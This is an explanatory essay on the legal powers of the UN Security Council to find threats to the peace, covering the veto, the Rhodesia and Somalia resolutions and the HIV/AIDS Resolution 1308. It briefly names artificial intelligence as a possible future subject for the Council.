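# Security Council findings of a threat to the peace for disease, climate change and artificial intelligence

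## What the Security Council may do before anyone is attacked

The United Nations Security Council has primary responsibility for keeping international peace and security. Its powers come from the UN Charter, a treaty that governments signed in 1945. The Council can give orders that every member state must obey, including orders to cut off trade, and it can authorise the use of force. The General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, can for the most part only discuss and recommend. The Council can use its powers before a war begins if it finds a "threat to the peace" under Article 39 of the Charter. A finding (lawyers also say determination) is the Council's formal statement, in a resolution, that such a threat exists.

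Governments in 1945 thought of threats to the peace mainly in terms of armies. Council members have since taken a wider view. They took up HIV/AIDS in 2000, Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020, though a veto stopped a resolution on climate change in 2021. Artificial intelligence again raises the question of what counts as a threat. Some people fear that a system could escape human control or that someone could use one to make a biological weapon, and either catastrophe could begin without a hostile state behind it. A few dozen articles of the Charter set out what the Council may lawfully do about any of these dangers, and its voting rule, which includes the veto, determines whether it can act at all.

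### Nine votes and no veto

The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms, and they cannot be re-elected immediately. Until 1965 the Council had eleven members, and a decision needed seven votes.

A Council decision now takes nine votes, and on procedural matters these can come from any members. On everything else, Article 27(3) requires nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", which is the source of the veto. Read literally, this would mean that all five permanent members had to vote yes. South Africa argued for roughly that reading before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, in the proceedings that led to *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971). The judges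 rejected it, noting that Council presidents and members had for many years uniformly treated voluntary abstention as no bar to adopting a resolution. A permanent member therefore has to vote against a resolution to veto it. One that does not fully agree with a draft but does not wish to veto it can abstain, as the United Nations' *Voting System* page explains.

Resolution 2504 of 2020 passed even though four of the five permanent members abstained and only one voted for it, according to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, an online commentary on Council procedure. Because no permanent member voted against it, the draft needed nine votes to pass, so at least eight of the ten elected members must have supported it. Four permanent members had not abstained together on a successful draft since 1973.

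A draft at the Council's 7354th meeting failed because it received eight votes in favour, one short of the nine it needed. The United States and Australia voted against it, and Lithuania, Nigeria, South Korea, Rwanda and the United Kingdom abstained. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement* points out that the American vote was not a veto, because a veto is a permanent member's "no" to a draft that would otherwise have passed. If one of the five abstaining members had voted yes, the American vote would have been a veto and the draft would still have failed. A permanent member can defeat a draft that the other fourteen members support, but a draft with nine votes in favour passes even if the other six members vote against it, as long as all six are elected members.

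The veto has two limits. First, it does not apply to procedural decisions. Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* confirms that these pass with nine votes even if a permanent member opposes them. Second, a party to a dispute must abstain from voting, but only on decisions under Chapter VI (peaceful settlement) and a related provision on regional settlement. The ICJ read this rule narrowly, holding that the duty to abstain arises only once the Council has determined that a dispute exists and that one of its members is a party. Chapter VII, which contains the enforcement powers, includes no duty to abstain, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself.

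### Responsibility, binding force and recommendation

The first purpose of the United Nations listed in Article 1 of the Charter includes collective measures for the "prevention and removal of threats to the peace". Article 24 gives the Security Council primary responsibility for peace and security, and the member states agree that it acts on their behalf. The Council must respect the Charter's purposes and principles when it does so. Under Article 25, the members agree to "accept and carry out" its decisions.

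Lawyers disagree about how much of what the Council adopts falls under UN members' promise to carry out its decisions. A common view, especially among Western governments, is that only Chapter VII resolutions bind. The ICJ took a different view in its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, which South Africa had administered under a mandate from the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. The General Assembly had terminated the mandate but had no power to make South Africa leave, so it turned to the Council. In 1970 the Council declared South Africa's continued presence illegal and called on all states to avoid dealings inconsistent with that declaration. The ICJ concluded that UN members had to comply, although the Council had not invoked Chapter VII.

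The ICJ concluded that the Security Council's decisions can bind states even when they are not enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Its reasoning was mostly textual. Article 25 refers to the Council's decisions without limiting them to enforcement, and it sits beside Article 24, outside Chapter VII. Articles 48 and 49 already oblige members to carry out enforcement measures, so Article 25 would add nothing if it covered only those. To the objection that the Council had merely exhorted states, the judges answered that whether a resolution is binding depends on its terms, the discussions behind it, the Charter articles the Council invoked and the other circumstances. A resolution that is a decision binds states outside the Council as well as Council members that voted against it.

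The opinion is advisory, and the judges divided 11 to 4 on the duties of other member states, so it has not ended the argument. In *COVID-19 and the Scope of the UN Security Council’s Mandate*, the international lawyer Pobjie (2021) builds on it to argue that the Council can take binding decisions on pandemics or the climate under Article 24 alone. She accepts that sanctions and force are available only under Chapter VII. Her reading of the Court is fair, but a government that wants to leave others in no doubt about their duties would be unwise to rely on it when Chapter VII is available.

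The Council's powers under Chapter VI are milder. Article 33 requires the parties to a dispute that is "likely to endanger" international peace and security to first seek a solution by negotiation, mediation, arbitration or other peaceful means of their choice. Article 34 lets the Council investigate any dispute, or any situation that might lead to international friction, to determine whether it poses that danger. The Council may then recommend a procedure for settling the matter (Article 36). It may recommend terms of settlement if the parties fail to settle and refer the dispute to it (Article 37), and it may also make recommendations if all the parties ask (Article 38). A state that ignores a recommendation may face political consequences, but it has not broken the Charter.

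### What a finding opens

Chapter VII begins with Article 39, under which the Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace, or an act of aggression. It may then make recommendations or decide on measures that states must carry out. Wilson's *Collective Security, ‘Threats to the Peace’, and the Ebola Outbreak* calls Article 39 the "gateway provision", an established label.

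In practice, the Council nearly always relies on the lowest of the three categories, a threat to the peace. Wilson counts only four situations in which it has found a breach of the peace: North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982, the war between Iran and Iraq (in a 1987 resolution) and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. All four were wars between states. He reports that the Council does not use the label "act of aggression". He finds no requirement that a threat to the peace involve an armed attack, a military danger or even a dispute.

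That leaves the Council wide discretion, though there is some legal limit. Pobjie cites a 1995 ruling by the appeals judges of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The judges described a threat to the peace as "more of a political concept" than aggression, but insisted that the Council stay within the purposes and principles of the Charter. Wilson thinks a finding would exceed the Council's powers only in an extreme case. On either account, getting enough votes for a finding is much harder than justifying it legally.

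Three kinds of measure follow in the next articles.

- Under Article 40 the Council may call on the parties to comply with provisional measures, such as a ceasefire, to keep a situation from getting worse. These do not prejudice anyone's rights or claims, but the Council must take account of a party's failure to comply.
- Article 41 covers measures short of force. It mentions the interruption of trade, of transport by rail, sea and air, and of postal, telegraphic and radio communication, as well as the breaking of diplomatic relations. The list opens with "may include", so the Council can go beyond it.
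- Article 42 covers force by air, sea or land, including blockade. The Council may turn to it if it considers that measures under Article 41 "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". It need not try sanctions first and watch them fail.

The Charter's drafters expected the Council to have troops available. In Article 43, members undertook to supply forces under special agreements, which they would negotiate as soon as possible. They never concluded those agreements, and the Council has instead authorised willing states to act, as it did before NATO's intervention in Libya in 2011. Military action under Article 42 therefore depends on states volunteering. By contrast, Article 48 lets the Council require all members, or some of them, to carry out sanctions. A state that suffers special economic problems as a result has a right under Article 50 to consult the Council about them,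 but no right to an exemption.

### Domestic affairs and other treaties

A government that dislikes the Council's attention will usually reply that the matter is its own business, and it often has a good case. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", and a country's hospitals, power stations and computer laboratories would ordinarily fall within that description.

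The same paragraph ends with an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Without it, the Council could do little about a danger that arises within one country, since the government there could defeat sanctions by calling the problem internal. The exception has mattered a good deal. Wilson lists human rights abuses, the humanitarian consequences of civil wars and the overthrow of elected governments among the situations in which the Council has found threats since the Cold War, all of which governments tend to regard as domestic. Because the wording exempts only enforcement measures, a government may still plead domestic jurisdiction against a Chapter VI recommendation, and probably also against the kind of Article 24 decision that Pobjie has in mind.

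A state also cannot rely on a treaty to avoid carrying out a binding Council decision. Under Article 103, if a member's obligations under the Charter conflict with its obligations under any other international agreement, those under the Charter prevail. Article 25 makes carrying out the Council's decisions a Charter obligation. So if a trade agreement commits a state to let certain goods through and the Council orders an embargo on them, the state must stop the goods. The trade agreement otherwise remains in force. Article 103 does not give the Council's recommendations the same effect, because they create no obligation.

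### How a matter reaches the Council

The Charter makes it easy to bring a danger to the Council's notice. Any UN member may do so under Article 35, whether or not the dispute or situation affects it. A state outside the UN may bring a dispute to which it is a party, if it accepts the Charter's duties of peaceful settlement for that dispute. The General Assembly may call the Council's attention to situations likely to endanger peace and security (Article 11(3)), and must refer any question of peace and security that requires action to the Council.

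Under Article 99, the Secretary-General, the UN's chief administrative officer, may bring to the Council's attention "any matter which in his opinion may threaten" international peace and security. He does not need any government's permission. His power is broader than the states' power in one way, since a "matter" need not be a dispute or a situation between countries. An epidemic or a new technology would qualify. However, he has no vote, and the Council does not have to act on what he raises.

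The Council has long treated the adoption of its agenda as procedural, so nine members can open a discussion over a permanent member's objection. Pobjie notes that some members have disputed whether the Council could consider HIV/AIDS or climate change at all, on the ground that these lay outside its responsibility under Article 24. A permanent member that loses this argument cannot prevent the discussion, but it can still veto any substantive resolution that results.

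### Why self-defence is narrower

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. The main exceptions are force that the Council authorises and self-defence under Article 51, which preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" against a UN member. The attacked state may respond alone or with allies. It must immediately report its actions to the Council, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace and security.

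| | Article 39: threat to the peace | Article 51: self-defence |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Council, by nine votes with no permanent member against | The attacked state in the first instance; a court may judge its claim later |
| Necessary event | No attack; a finding by the Council that a threat exists | An armed attack on a UN member |
| Permitted response | Recommendations, provisional measures, sanctions and other measures short of force, or force | Force in self-defence, with an immediate report to the Council |
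| Who may respond | All member states, or those that the Council selects | The attacked state and states that help it |

Uganda's war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) shows how strictly judges can apply the armed-attack condition. In the ICJ's *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), Uganda said that its troops had been in the country with the government's consent until 11 September 1998, and that it decided on that date to act in self-defence. It cited cross-border raids by a rebel group, the Allied Democratic Forces, and alleged that the DRC and Sudan were conspiring with the rebels.

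The ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005* (2005) records the judges' view that instability in the DRC had harmed the security of Uganda and other neighbours. The court nevertheless rejected Uganda's plea of self-defence and found a grave violation of the ban on force. Uganda had never claimed that the DRC's own armed forces attacked it, and there was no satisfactory proof that the Congolese government was involved, directly or indirectly, in the rebels' raids. Uganda had also not reported to the Security Council the events that it said required it to act. The operation's stated aim, to secure Uganda's "legitimate security interests", did not fit the definition of self-defence in international law.

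Some governments and lawyers hold that the right of self-defence also covers an attack that is imminent but has not yet begun. Even on that view there must be an attacker, and there is none when the danger is a virus, a rising sea or an AI system that its developers have lost control of by accident. The Council could act on the kind of insecurity that Uganda described even if nobody had proved who sent the rebels. It would need nine votes in favour and none against from a permanent member, whereas a state that has suffered an armed attack can defend itself without a vote.

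## How the Council words a finding, and what the wording changes

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. Early proposals would have let the Council make a finding only after attempts to settle a dispute had failed. According to the drafting history Pobjie cites, the drafters dropped this condition because it restricted the Council's discretion. What counts as a threat has therefore depended on what the Council was willing to call one, and its members' views have changed a good deal since 1945.

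### From Southern Rhodesia to Somalia

In its early years the Council used the term "threat to the peace" for military dangers, mainly force across a border. But in November 1965 it applied the term to Southern Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), a British colony whose white minority government had just declared independence. No foreign army had attacked, and Britain regarded the declaration as an act of rebellion. In *Resolution 217 (1965)*, the Council determined that the situation's "continuance in time" was a threat to international peace and security. It called on Britain to quell the rebellion and on all states to do their utmost to break off economic relations with the colony, including trade in oil. The resolution did not mention Chapter VII.

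In April 1966 an oil tanker reached Beira, a port in Portuguese-ruled Mozambique with a pipeline to Rhodesia, and a second was approaching. The Council responded with *Resolution 221 (1966)*, which found a "threat to the peace", the exact words of Article 39, but again did not mention Chapter VII. The resolution called upon Britain to keep such ships out of Beira "by the use of force if necessary", and empowered it to detain one of them, the *Joanna V*, if she unloaded her oil there.

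The rebellion continued, and in December the Council went further. In *Security Council resolution 232 (1966)*, it acted "in accordance with Articles 39 and 41" and decided that all UN members "shall prevent" imports of Rhodesian asbestos, chrome, tobacco, copper and several other goods. Members also had to stop supplies of arms, aircraft, motor vehicles and oil to Rhodesia, even under contracts their companies had already signed. The Council reminded them that failure to comply would violate Article 25. The vote was eleven to none, with France, the Soviet Union, Bulgaria and Mali abstaining. The Council returned to the longer phrase, "a threat to international peace and security", for its finding.

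Pobjie traces a broader idea of peace, which includes respect for human rights, to the Rhodesian case. The wording partly supports her, because in 1965 the Council had condemned "the usurpation of power by a racist settler minority". But Rhodesia was an easy case in one respect, because Britain was responsible for the territory and did not oppose the measures, so the Council was not overriding a government that other states recognised.

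The larger change came after the Cold War. In 1991 the Council treated the flight of Kurds from northern Iraq across the country's borders as a threat to international peace and security. On 31 January 1992 it held its first meeting of heads of state and government, and leaders of all five permanent members spoke. The meeting ended with a presidential statement, which carries less weight than a resolution. All Council members agree on the text of such a statement, and the president reads it out. In this one, the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1992), the members declared that the absence of war between states does not by itself ensure peace and security. They said that non-military sources of instability, including humanitarian and ecological ones, "have become threats to peace and security".

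Pobjie suggests that this statement was the ideological foundation for the widening that followed. In 1992 the leaders accepted that an ecological problem could threaten peace, but they did not promise that the Council would deal with it. The next sentence of the statement assigns the solution of such problems to the UN "membership as a whole, working through the appropriate bodies". By contrast, the leaders wrote that the spread of weapons of mass destruction "constitutes a threat to international peace and security", and they committed themselves to take appropriate action to prevent it.

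Two resolutions on Somalia show how quickly the Council's position changed in 1992. In *Resolution 733 (1992)*, adopted eight days before the summit, the Council was "concerned" that the continuation of the civil war constituted a threat, a judgement it attributed to a report by the Secretary-General. It also mentioned the consequences for stability and peace in the region. In *Resolution 794 (1992)*, adopted on 3 December, the Council made the determination itself. It identified the threat as "the magnitude of the human tragedy caused by the conflict in Somalia", made worse by obstacles to the delivery of aid, and dropped the passage about the region. It authorised the Secretary-General and willing states to use "all necessary means" to make relief operations secure, and the United States led the force.

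The Council had thus treated the suffering of people inside one country as a ground for military action. The precedent is limited, though, because a war had caused the tragedy, and the Council did not suggest that a famine in a peaceful country would be enough. The preamble also stresses the "unique character" of the situation, presumably to reassure governments that feared similar action against themselves.

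From 2001 the Council described terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction as threats without tying them to particular crises. In 2019 it named wildlife poaching and trafficking as a factor threatening peace in the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

### Reading a resolution in four steps

A resolution opens with a preamble that gives the Council's reasons, followed by numbered operative paragraphs that state what the Council wants done. A finding can appear in either part. The Council put it in the first operative paragraph for Rhodesia and in the preamble for Somalia.

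1. **The phrase.** At the weak end, the Council said in 2000 that HIV/AIDS "may pose a risk" to stability and security if unchecked, wording that Villarreal (2021), in *The Security Council and COVID-19*, calls hypothetical. In 2020 it considered COVID-19 "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security", which repeats the language of Article 33 and so points to Chapter VI. A finding that the continuance of a situation is a threat, as in the first Rhodesian case, is stronger. The Council's firmest wording is that something "constitutes a threat", which it used for Ebola in 2014.

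2. **Chapter VII.** The Council may invoke the chapter for a whole resolution or for part of it. In Resolution 232 it cited Articles 39 and 41 just before the first operative paragraph, so the citation covers everything that follows. In Resolution 794 it invoked Chapter VII only in paragraph 10, on securing relief operations, and paragraph 16, on enforcing an earlier arms embargo. Silence does not settle the matter, because the Council authorised force at Beira without naming the chapter.

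3. **The verb.** "Decides" is the clearest sign of a duty, provided that the Council is deciding what states must do. In Resolution 216, eight days before Resolution 217, it "decides to call upon" states not to recognise the Rhodesian regime, which is a decision to make an appeal. "Demands" is forceful but leaves more room for argument. "Urges", "encourages" and "invites" normally leave governments free to refuse. "Calls upon" is the hardest to classify. It usually introduces an appeal, yet the resolution on Namibia that the ICJ held to be binding in 1971 used it too.

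4. **The addressee.** A duty may fall on all states, on one state or on nobody outside the UN. In Resolution 232 the Council bound the UN's members but could only urge non-members to follow. In Resolution 794 it demanded that the Somali factions cease fire. Militias have never made the promise in Article 25, so the legal force of such a demand is less certain. Many decisions concern only the Council's own work, such as the decision to keep a subject on its agenda.

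| Resolution | Phrase | Chapter VII | Main verb and addressee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 217 (1965) | Continuance is a "threat to international peace and security" | Not invoked | "Calls upon" Britain and all states |
| Resolution 221 (1966) | "Threat to the peace" | Not invoked | "Calls upon" Britain to use force if necessary |
| Resolution 232 (1966) | "Threat to international peace and security" | Articles 39 and 41 | "Decides" that all UN members shall stop listed trade |
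| Resolution 794 (1992) | "Threat to international peace and security" | Paragraphs 10 and 16 only | "Demands" action by the factions; "authorizes" willing states to act |

These signs do not always appear together. Of the two Rhodesian resolutions of 1966, one uses Article 39's exact phrase without citing the article, and the other cites the article but uses a different phrase. A government that wants to know whether it must change its own law or stop a shipment should look first for Chapter VII and for a decision about what states "shall" do, because the phrase in the preamble is less informative.

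### The argument from Article 24(1)

Pobjie gives the phrase much more weight. She examines four resolutions on epidemics, adopted between 2011 and 2020, and notes that none of them uses the exact words "threat to the peace". She concludes that the Council was acting within its general responsibility for international peace and security under Article 24(1) and made no finding under Article 39. On her account, every threat to the peace is also a threat to international peace and security, but the reverse is not true. She thinks it reasonable to require a more probable and more serious danger for a "threat to the peace", because that finding allows the Council to impose sanctions and authorize force.

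She reads the "and" in the longer phrase as "or", because the Charter is meant to protect both peace and security. On her reading, danger to either is enough, which answers the possible objection that the longer phrase should be harder to satisfy because it requires danger to both.

She claims that the Council can take binding decisions under Article 24 alone, though it cannot impose sanctions or use force on that basis. Her argument rests partly on Article 24(2), which refers to the "specific powers" that other chapters grant to the Council. She infers that Article 24(1) must itself confer general powers, and that the list in Article 24(2) is incomplete. The ICJ reasoned similarly about Namibia in 1971, holding that the mention of express powers did not exclude implied ones. She offers the COVID-19 ceasefire demand as a possible example of such a decision, but concedes that its binding force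 is unclear.

Nigel White, whom she quotes, goes further and argues that even the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda are exercises of the Council's general powers under Article 24, although most people presume they rest on Chapter VII. The jurist Hans Kelsen considered a narrower reading, in which Article 24(1) merely stresses the Council's political importance and adds no legal power. The ICJ's opinion on Namibia counts against that reading.

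Pobjie's own evidence weakens the first part of her argument. In Resolution 794 on Somalia and in Resolution 955, which created the Rwanda tribunal in 1994, the Council found a "threat to international peace and security" and still adopted Chapter VII measures. She adds later examples on Haiti and al-Qaida. Her explanation is that negotiators are usually not lawyers and may leave the wording ambiguous on purpose when members disagree. That is very likely true, but if drafters use the phrases so loosely, nobody can tell from the phrase alone which article they had in mind.

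Resolution 232 of 1966 makes the difficulty worse, because the Council cited Article 39 by number and then used the longer phrase for its finding. The inconsistency is therefore much older than the 1990s resolutions she discusses, and it began with the first case in the widening she describes.

She criticises the international lawyer Erika de Wet for treating the phrases as equivalent. De Wet's list of "threats to the peace" includes terrorism, small-arms trafficking in West Africa and the prospect of a nuclear test, all of which the Council had described in other words. Wilson also reads the Ebola finding as one under Article 39. Villarreal acknowledges that the Council's terminology has not been fully consistent, but he too assumes that the Council can find a "threat to international peace and security" under that article.

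De Wet's approach fits the record better. When the Council determines that something "constitutes a threat", the choice between "the peace" and "international peace and security" reveals little. The phrase "likely to endanger" is more informative, because the Charter uses it in Chapter VI and the Council has an obvious reason to prefer it when it wants to avoid enforcement. Pobjie, following Kelsen, gives "likely to endanger" and "threat to international peace and security" the same meaning, which obscures a distinction that diplomats seem to notice.

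This dispute matters less in practice than the amount written about it might suggest. If the phrases are equivalent, the Ebola finding already allowed the Council to impose measures under Article 41, and it chose not to. If they are not, the Council would first have needed a further finding, which it could have adopted in the same resolution as the sanctions, with the same nine votes.

Pobjie's claim that the Council can bind states outside Chapter VII does not depend on the phrase, and it is better supported. It also has a practical appeal, because sanctions are designed for a government or group that can change its behaviour, whereas an epidemic may have no culprit. Pobjie expects governments to resist the weaker label, "likely to endanger", less than a "threat to the peace". She cites the Council's handling of Franco's Spain, where members probably avoided the stronger label because they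 were wary of sanctions or military measures. But a government that avoids a label to avoid obligations is unlikely to welcome binding orders under a different one. It can accept "likely to endanger" in the preamble and insist on the non-binding "encourages" in the operative paragraphs.

### Legal limits and the courts

Even if the label is largely a political choice, appeals judges at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 1995 that the Council must act within the Charter's purposes and principles. Kelsen had thought the choice lay completely within the Council's discretion. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb on trial before the tribunal, argued that the Council had no power to create it. The judges agreed to consider his argument and held that the Charter does not leave the Council "unbound by law", but they ruled against him. There had been a war in the former Yugoslavia, so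 the existence of a threat was hardly in doubt.

Pobjie collects further limits that lawyers have proposed. The Council must act in good faith, although bad faith is hard to prove. It is also subject to *jus cogens*, the few rules from which no state may depart, such as the prohibition of genocide. Judge Lauterpacht said in a 1993 ICJ case that a resolution requiring states to take part in genocide would plainly be unacceptable. Inger Österdahl, a scholar of Article 39, regards *jus cogens* as the only real legal limit on the Council.

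Most of these rules limit what the Council can order and have little to do with the finding itself. Calling a disease a threat to the peace violates nobody's rights, but a trade ban that deprived a population of medicine might, so a challenge to the ban would have a better chance than a challenge to the finding.

Courts seldom get to rule on the Council's findings, and none has a general power to annul its resolutions. The ICJ hears disputes between states that accept its jurisdiction, and it gives advisory opinions when authorised UN bodies ask for them. In 1962 it held that each UN organ must, at least in the first place, determine its own jurisdiction. In its later Namibia opinion it disclaimed any power of judicial review over UN organs, but still examined the objections to the resolutions. Tadić could raise the issue because the Council had created the court that was trying him.

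Pobjie adds that even the legal effect of an unlawful decision is unclear. De Wet, who also sees only a limited role for the ICJ, proposes letting states reject an illegal resolution as a last resort. This would give the limits on the Council some force, but it would also let governments under sanctions decide whether those sanctions were lawful, and most would conclude that they were unlawful.

The Council's own practice loosens the limits further. Under the general law of treaties, the way parties apply a treaty can help show what it means, and so can the practice of a UN organ. The ICJ relied on such practice when it accepted that a permanent member's abstention is not a veto. Pobjie applies the same reasoning to the Council's mandate, arguing that a resolution passed without dissent and generally accepted by UN members is evidence of what "international peace and security" means. Silence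 may count as acceptance. A government that thinks a subject lies outside the mandate therefore has good reason to object to the first resolution on it, even if that resolution calls for no action on the government's part.

### What "peace" now covers

Scholars call the absence of armed conflict negative peace. Positive peace includes the conditions that allow people to live safely. It overlaps with human security, which the UN Development Programme described in 1994 as safety from chronic threats such as hunger, disease and repression. A Council committed to positive peace could act against an epidemic because the disease kills people, whereas a Council that protects only negative peace would need to find that the epidemic makes fighting more likely.

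The broad view has support. Christian Tomuschat, in the 2012 edition of a leading commentary on the Charter, wrote that lawyers "must" abandon the interpretation that confines international peace and security to negative peace. Robert Cryer described Council practice as moving towards protecting the common interests of humanity wherever someone violates them. The finding on Somalia is the best evidence for this, because the Council named human suffering as the threat and no longer mentioned the region.

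Michael Matheson, a specialist on the Council's powers, reads the practice more narrowly. He notes that the Council has acted on internal crises that could plausibly cause international conflict or destabilise neighbouring countries. Anne Peters, another international lawyer, discussed wildlife trafficking in 2014 and found that the expanded notion of peace still had some cross-border element. The resolutions on disease also fit a narrow reading. Villarreal distinguishes outbreaks during an existing conflict, such as Ebola in the DRC from 2018, from those the Council treats as threats in themselves, such as Ebola in West Africa in 2014. Even in West Africa, he explains, the concern was that the disease would cause civil unrest and damage state institutions.

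The narrower reading is closer to what the Council has done. Peace now means more than the absence of war between states, since civil wars, mass flight and state collapse can all count as threats to it. The Council will also accept almost anything as the cause, including a virus or the ivory trade. But it has rarely treated harm to people as sufficient without some link to violence or disorder. Governments that want a finding on a non-military danger will therefore do better to explain how it would lead to fighting or state collapse than to rely on the number of people it might kill.

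## How HIV/AIDS reached the Council's agenda in Resolution 1308

The Security Council first discussed a disease as a security problem on 10 January 2000, when its opening meeting of the year was about AIDS in Africa. HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, had infected more than 50 million people worldwide in about twenty years, and some 23 million people in sub-Saharan Africa were living with it. More than forty people spoke, and the meeting lasted over seven hours, according to the United Nations press release *Security Council Holds Debate on Impact of AIDS On Peace and Security* (2000).

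The United States had pressed for the meeting. It held the Council's presidency, which passes to a different member each month, and its ambassador, Richard Holbrooke, devoted January to Africa. Holbrooke had already written to officials of the UN mission in Cambodia about AIDS, after visiting the country as a private citizen in 1992, because he believed the mission's forces were spreading the disease. Vice-President Al Gore chaired the opening of the January meeting and announced that the administration would ask Congress for another $100 million to fight AIDS abroad, which would bring the total to $325 million.

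### A death toll or a cause of war

Gore and Kofi Annan, the Secretary-General, gave different reasons for bringing AIDS to the Council. For Gore, the deaths were reason enough to act. At the morning session, recorded in *4087th Meeting* (2000), he argued that "the heart of the security agenda is protecting lives" and said AIDS would kill about as many people in the coming decade as had died in all the wars of the twentieth century.

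Annan also said that AIDS had killed about ten times more Africans in the previous year than armed conflict had. He then explained how the disease could lead to violence. It was overwhelming health services, killing teachers and health workers, and leaving millions of orphans. The resulting economic and social crises threatened political stability and would bring more conflict to societies that were already unstable. War would then spread the infection further by displacing people and closing clinics.

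Annan suggested that the Council had a modest role, which was to keep conflict from spreading AIDS and from hindering those trying to control it. Canada made a similar point that afternoon, in *4087th Meeting (Resumption 1)* (2000), saying that the most obvious contribution the Council could make was to prevent and resolve African wars, which was already its job. The British ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, put aside his prepared speech and asked how the Council meant to follow up on the meeting. He thought that holding it had been the main work of the day and that more rhetoric would not help.

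### The doubters

When the Council returned to the subject on 17 July, Holbrooke recalled that at the beginning of January it had been unclear whether members could discuss AIDS in the chamber at all (*4172nd meeting*, 2000). In March his delegation had still wondered whether it could get even a preamble clause into a resolution. He did not name the doubters, but he assured "my friends who are concerned about the issue of sovereignty" that the draft took no authority away from any country.

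Most of the doubts delegates voiced in July concerned the division of labour within the UN. Namibia, which had a severe epidemic of its own, supported the draft but said that HIV/AIDS did not fall directly within the Council's purview. Britain said that the Council did not have the main responsibility for tackling the pandemic, and Ukraine wanted the General Assembly to take the central role. The delegate from Indonesia, which was not a Council member, asked whether HIV and peacekeeping were "genuinely interrelated" or "meant to be interrelated". He could see a tangible connection only on the medical side of peacekeeping. All the Council members except China and Russia spoke before the head of the UN's AIDS programme gave his closing reply.

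The Americans had worked to reassure the other UN bodies. After the January meeting, Holbrooke (2000) wrote that Council members wanted to explore further cooperation with the Economic and Social Council, the UN organ that deals with development and health. The Economic and Social Council held a special meeting on AIDS in February. The resolution's preamble stresses the important roles of the Economic and Social Council and the General Assembly.

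### Why the text is about peacekeepers

The more important concession was to narrow the subject. The agenda item in January was "the impact of AIDS on peace and security in Africa", but by July it was HIV/AIDS and international peacekeeping operations. The Council creates peacekeeping missions and sets their mandates, so even a government with a strict view of its powers could hardly object to its considering the troops' health. Holbrooke told the July meeting that the draft concentrated on the area where the Council had primary responsibility. Jamaica, which held the presidency that month, argued that the Council had a responsibility because AIDS might make peacekeeping less effective.

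The governments that supplied the troops had sensitivities too, and the Council consulted them on 11 July, which Canada considered early enough for their views to affect the draft. Holbrooke called it an "unpleasant truth" that peacekeepers without proper training might be spreading AIDS. Greenstock quickly added that nobody meant to denigrate them. In the resolution, the Council expressed concern that the disease could harm peacekeepers' health, but said nothing as direct about the risk they could pose to the people around them. Holbrooke also accepted that the UN could not make states test their soldiers against their will, because that would violate national sovereignty.

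The Council adopted *Resolution 1308 (2000)* unanimously on the same day. It has six operative paragraphs.

| Paragraph | Main verb | Addressee | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Expresses concern" | Nobody | Possible damage to peacekeepers' health |
| 2 | "Encourages" | Interested member states | Strategies for education, voluntary testing and treatment of their personnel |
| 3 | "Requests" | The Secretary-General | Training of peacekeepers before and during deployment |
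| 4 | "Encourages" | Interested member states | Cooperation between national bodies on the same policies |
| 5 | "Encourages" | UNAIDS, the UN's joint programme on HIV/AIDS | Profiles of each country's policies |
| 6 | "Expresses keen interest" | UN bodies, states, industry and others | Further discussion of treatment and prevention |

Bangladesh wanted the operative part to say more about the effects of AIDS on whole societies. Only the last paragraph clearly covers more than uniformed personnel, and it only expresses interest in further discussion. The UN's library catalogue describes *Resolution 1308* more bluntly than the speeches did, as a resolution on the provision of HIV prevention training for peacekeeping personnel.

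### A risk, if unchecked

By the four-step test, Resolution 1308 contains no finding of a threat and creates no binding duty for any state. In the preamble, the Council stressed that the pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". Both "if unchecked" and "may" make this statement conditional. "Stability and security" is not the Charter's phrase, and the words "threat" and "endanger" do not appear. The Council did not mention Chapter VII, but it did bear in mind its "primary responsibility for the maintenance of international peace and security", which points to Article 24.

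Resolution 1308 also uses mild verbs. In paragraph 2 the Council "encourages" states that are "interested" to "consider developing" strategies, so a government could comply without developing any. The request to the Secretary-General is stronger, since UN staff answer to him, but it imposes no duty on governments.

Several people at the July meeting described the text as stronger than it was. Peter Piot, the head of UNAIDS, told members that the draft "urges" all states to introduce voluntary testing for their forces, and said that no health or development issue before AIDS had been regarded as a threat to world peace. Holbrooke thought the vote would show recognition that AIDS was as great a security challenge as any since the founding of the UN. *International Peace and Security, and Pandemics*, a later paper by Security Council Report, wrongly attributes to Resolution 1308 a passage that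 calls HIV one of the "most formidable challenges" to the development, progress and stability of societies. Those words match a passage that the Global Observatory, an international affairs website, quotes from a resolution the Council adopted eleven years later.

### Training, testing and Resolution 1983

Much of what the Council encouraged in 2000 had already begun. The UN's peacekeeping department was running courses for trainers and had started to supply condoms. Uganda's delegate said his country's army had run awareness campaigns long before the Security Council considered the subject. UNAIDS had set up a humanitarian unit in June and was discussing with the department training and a medical policy for mission staff. UNAIDS and the department signed a cooperation agreement in January 2001, and larger missions later received their own AIDS advisers.

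UN policy kept testing voluntary. Piot had argued that testing without consent and confidentiality does nothing for public health and often drives an epidemic underground. National practice varied. The United States tested all soldiers before sending them abroad and kept infected soldiers home for treatment. Uganda made its support conditional on help for poor countries to test and treat their soldiers, but the resolution promised no money.

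The following year, the Council repeated in *Presidential Statement nº S/PRST/2001/16* (2001) that the pandemic "may pose a risk", without strengthening its language.

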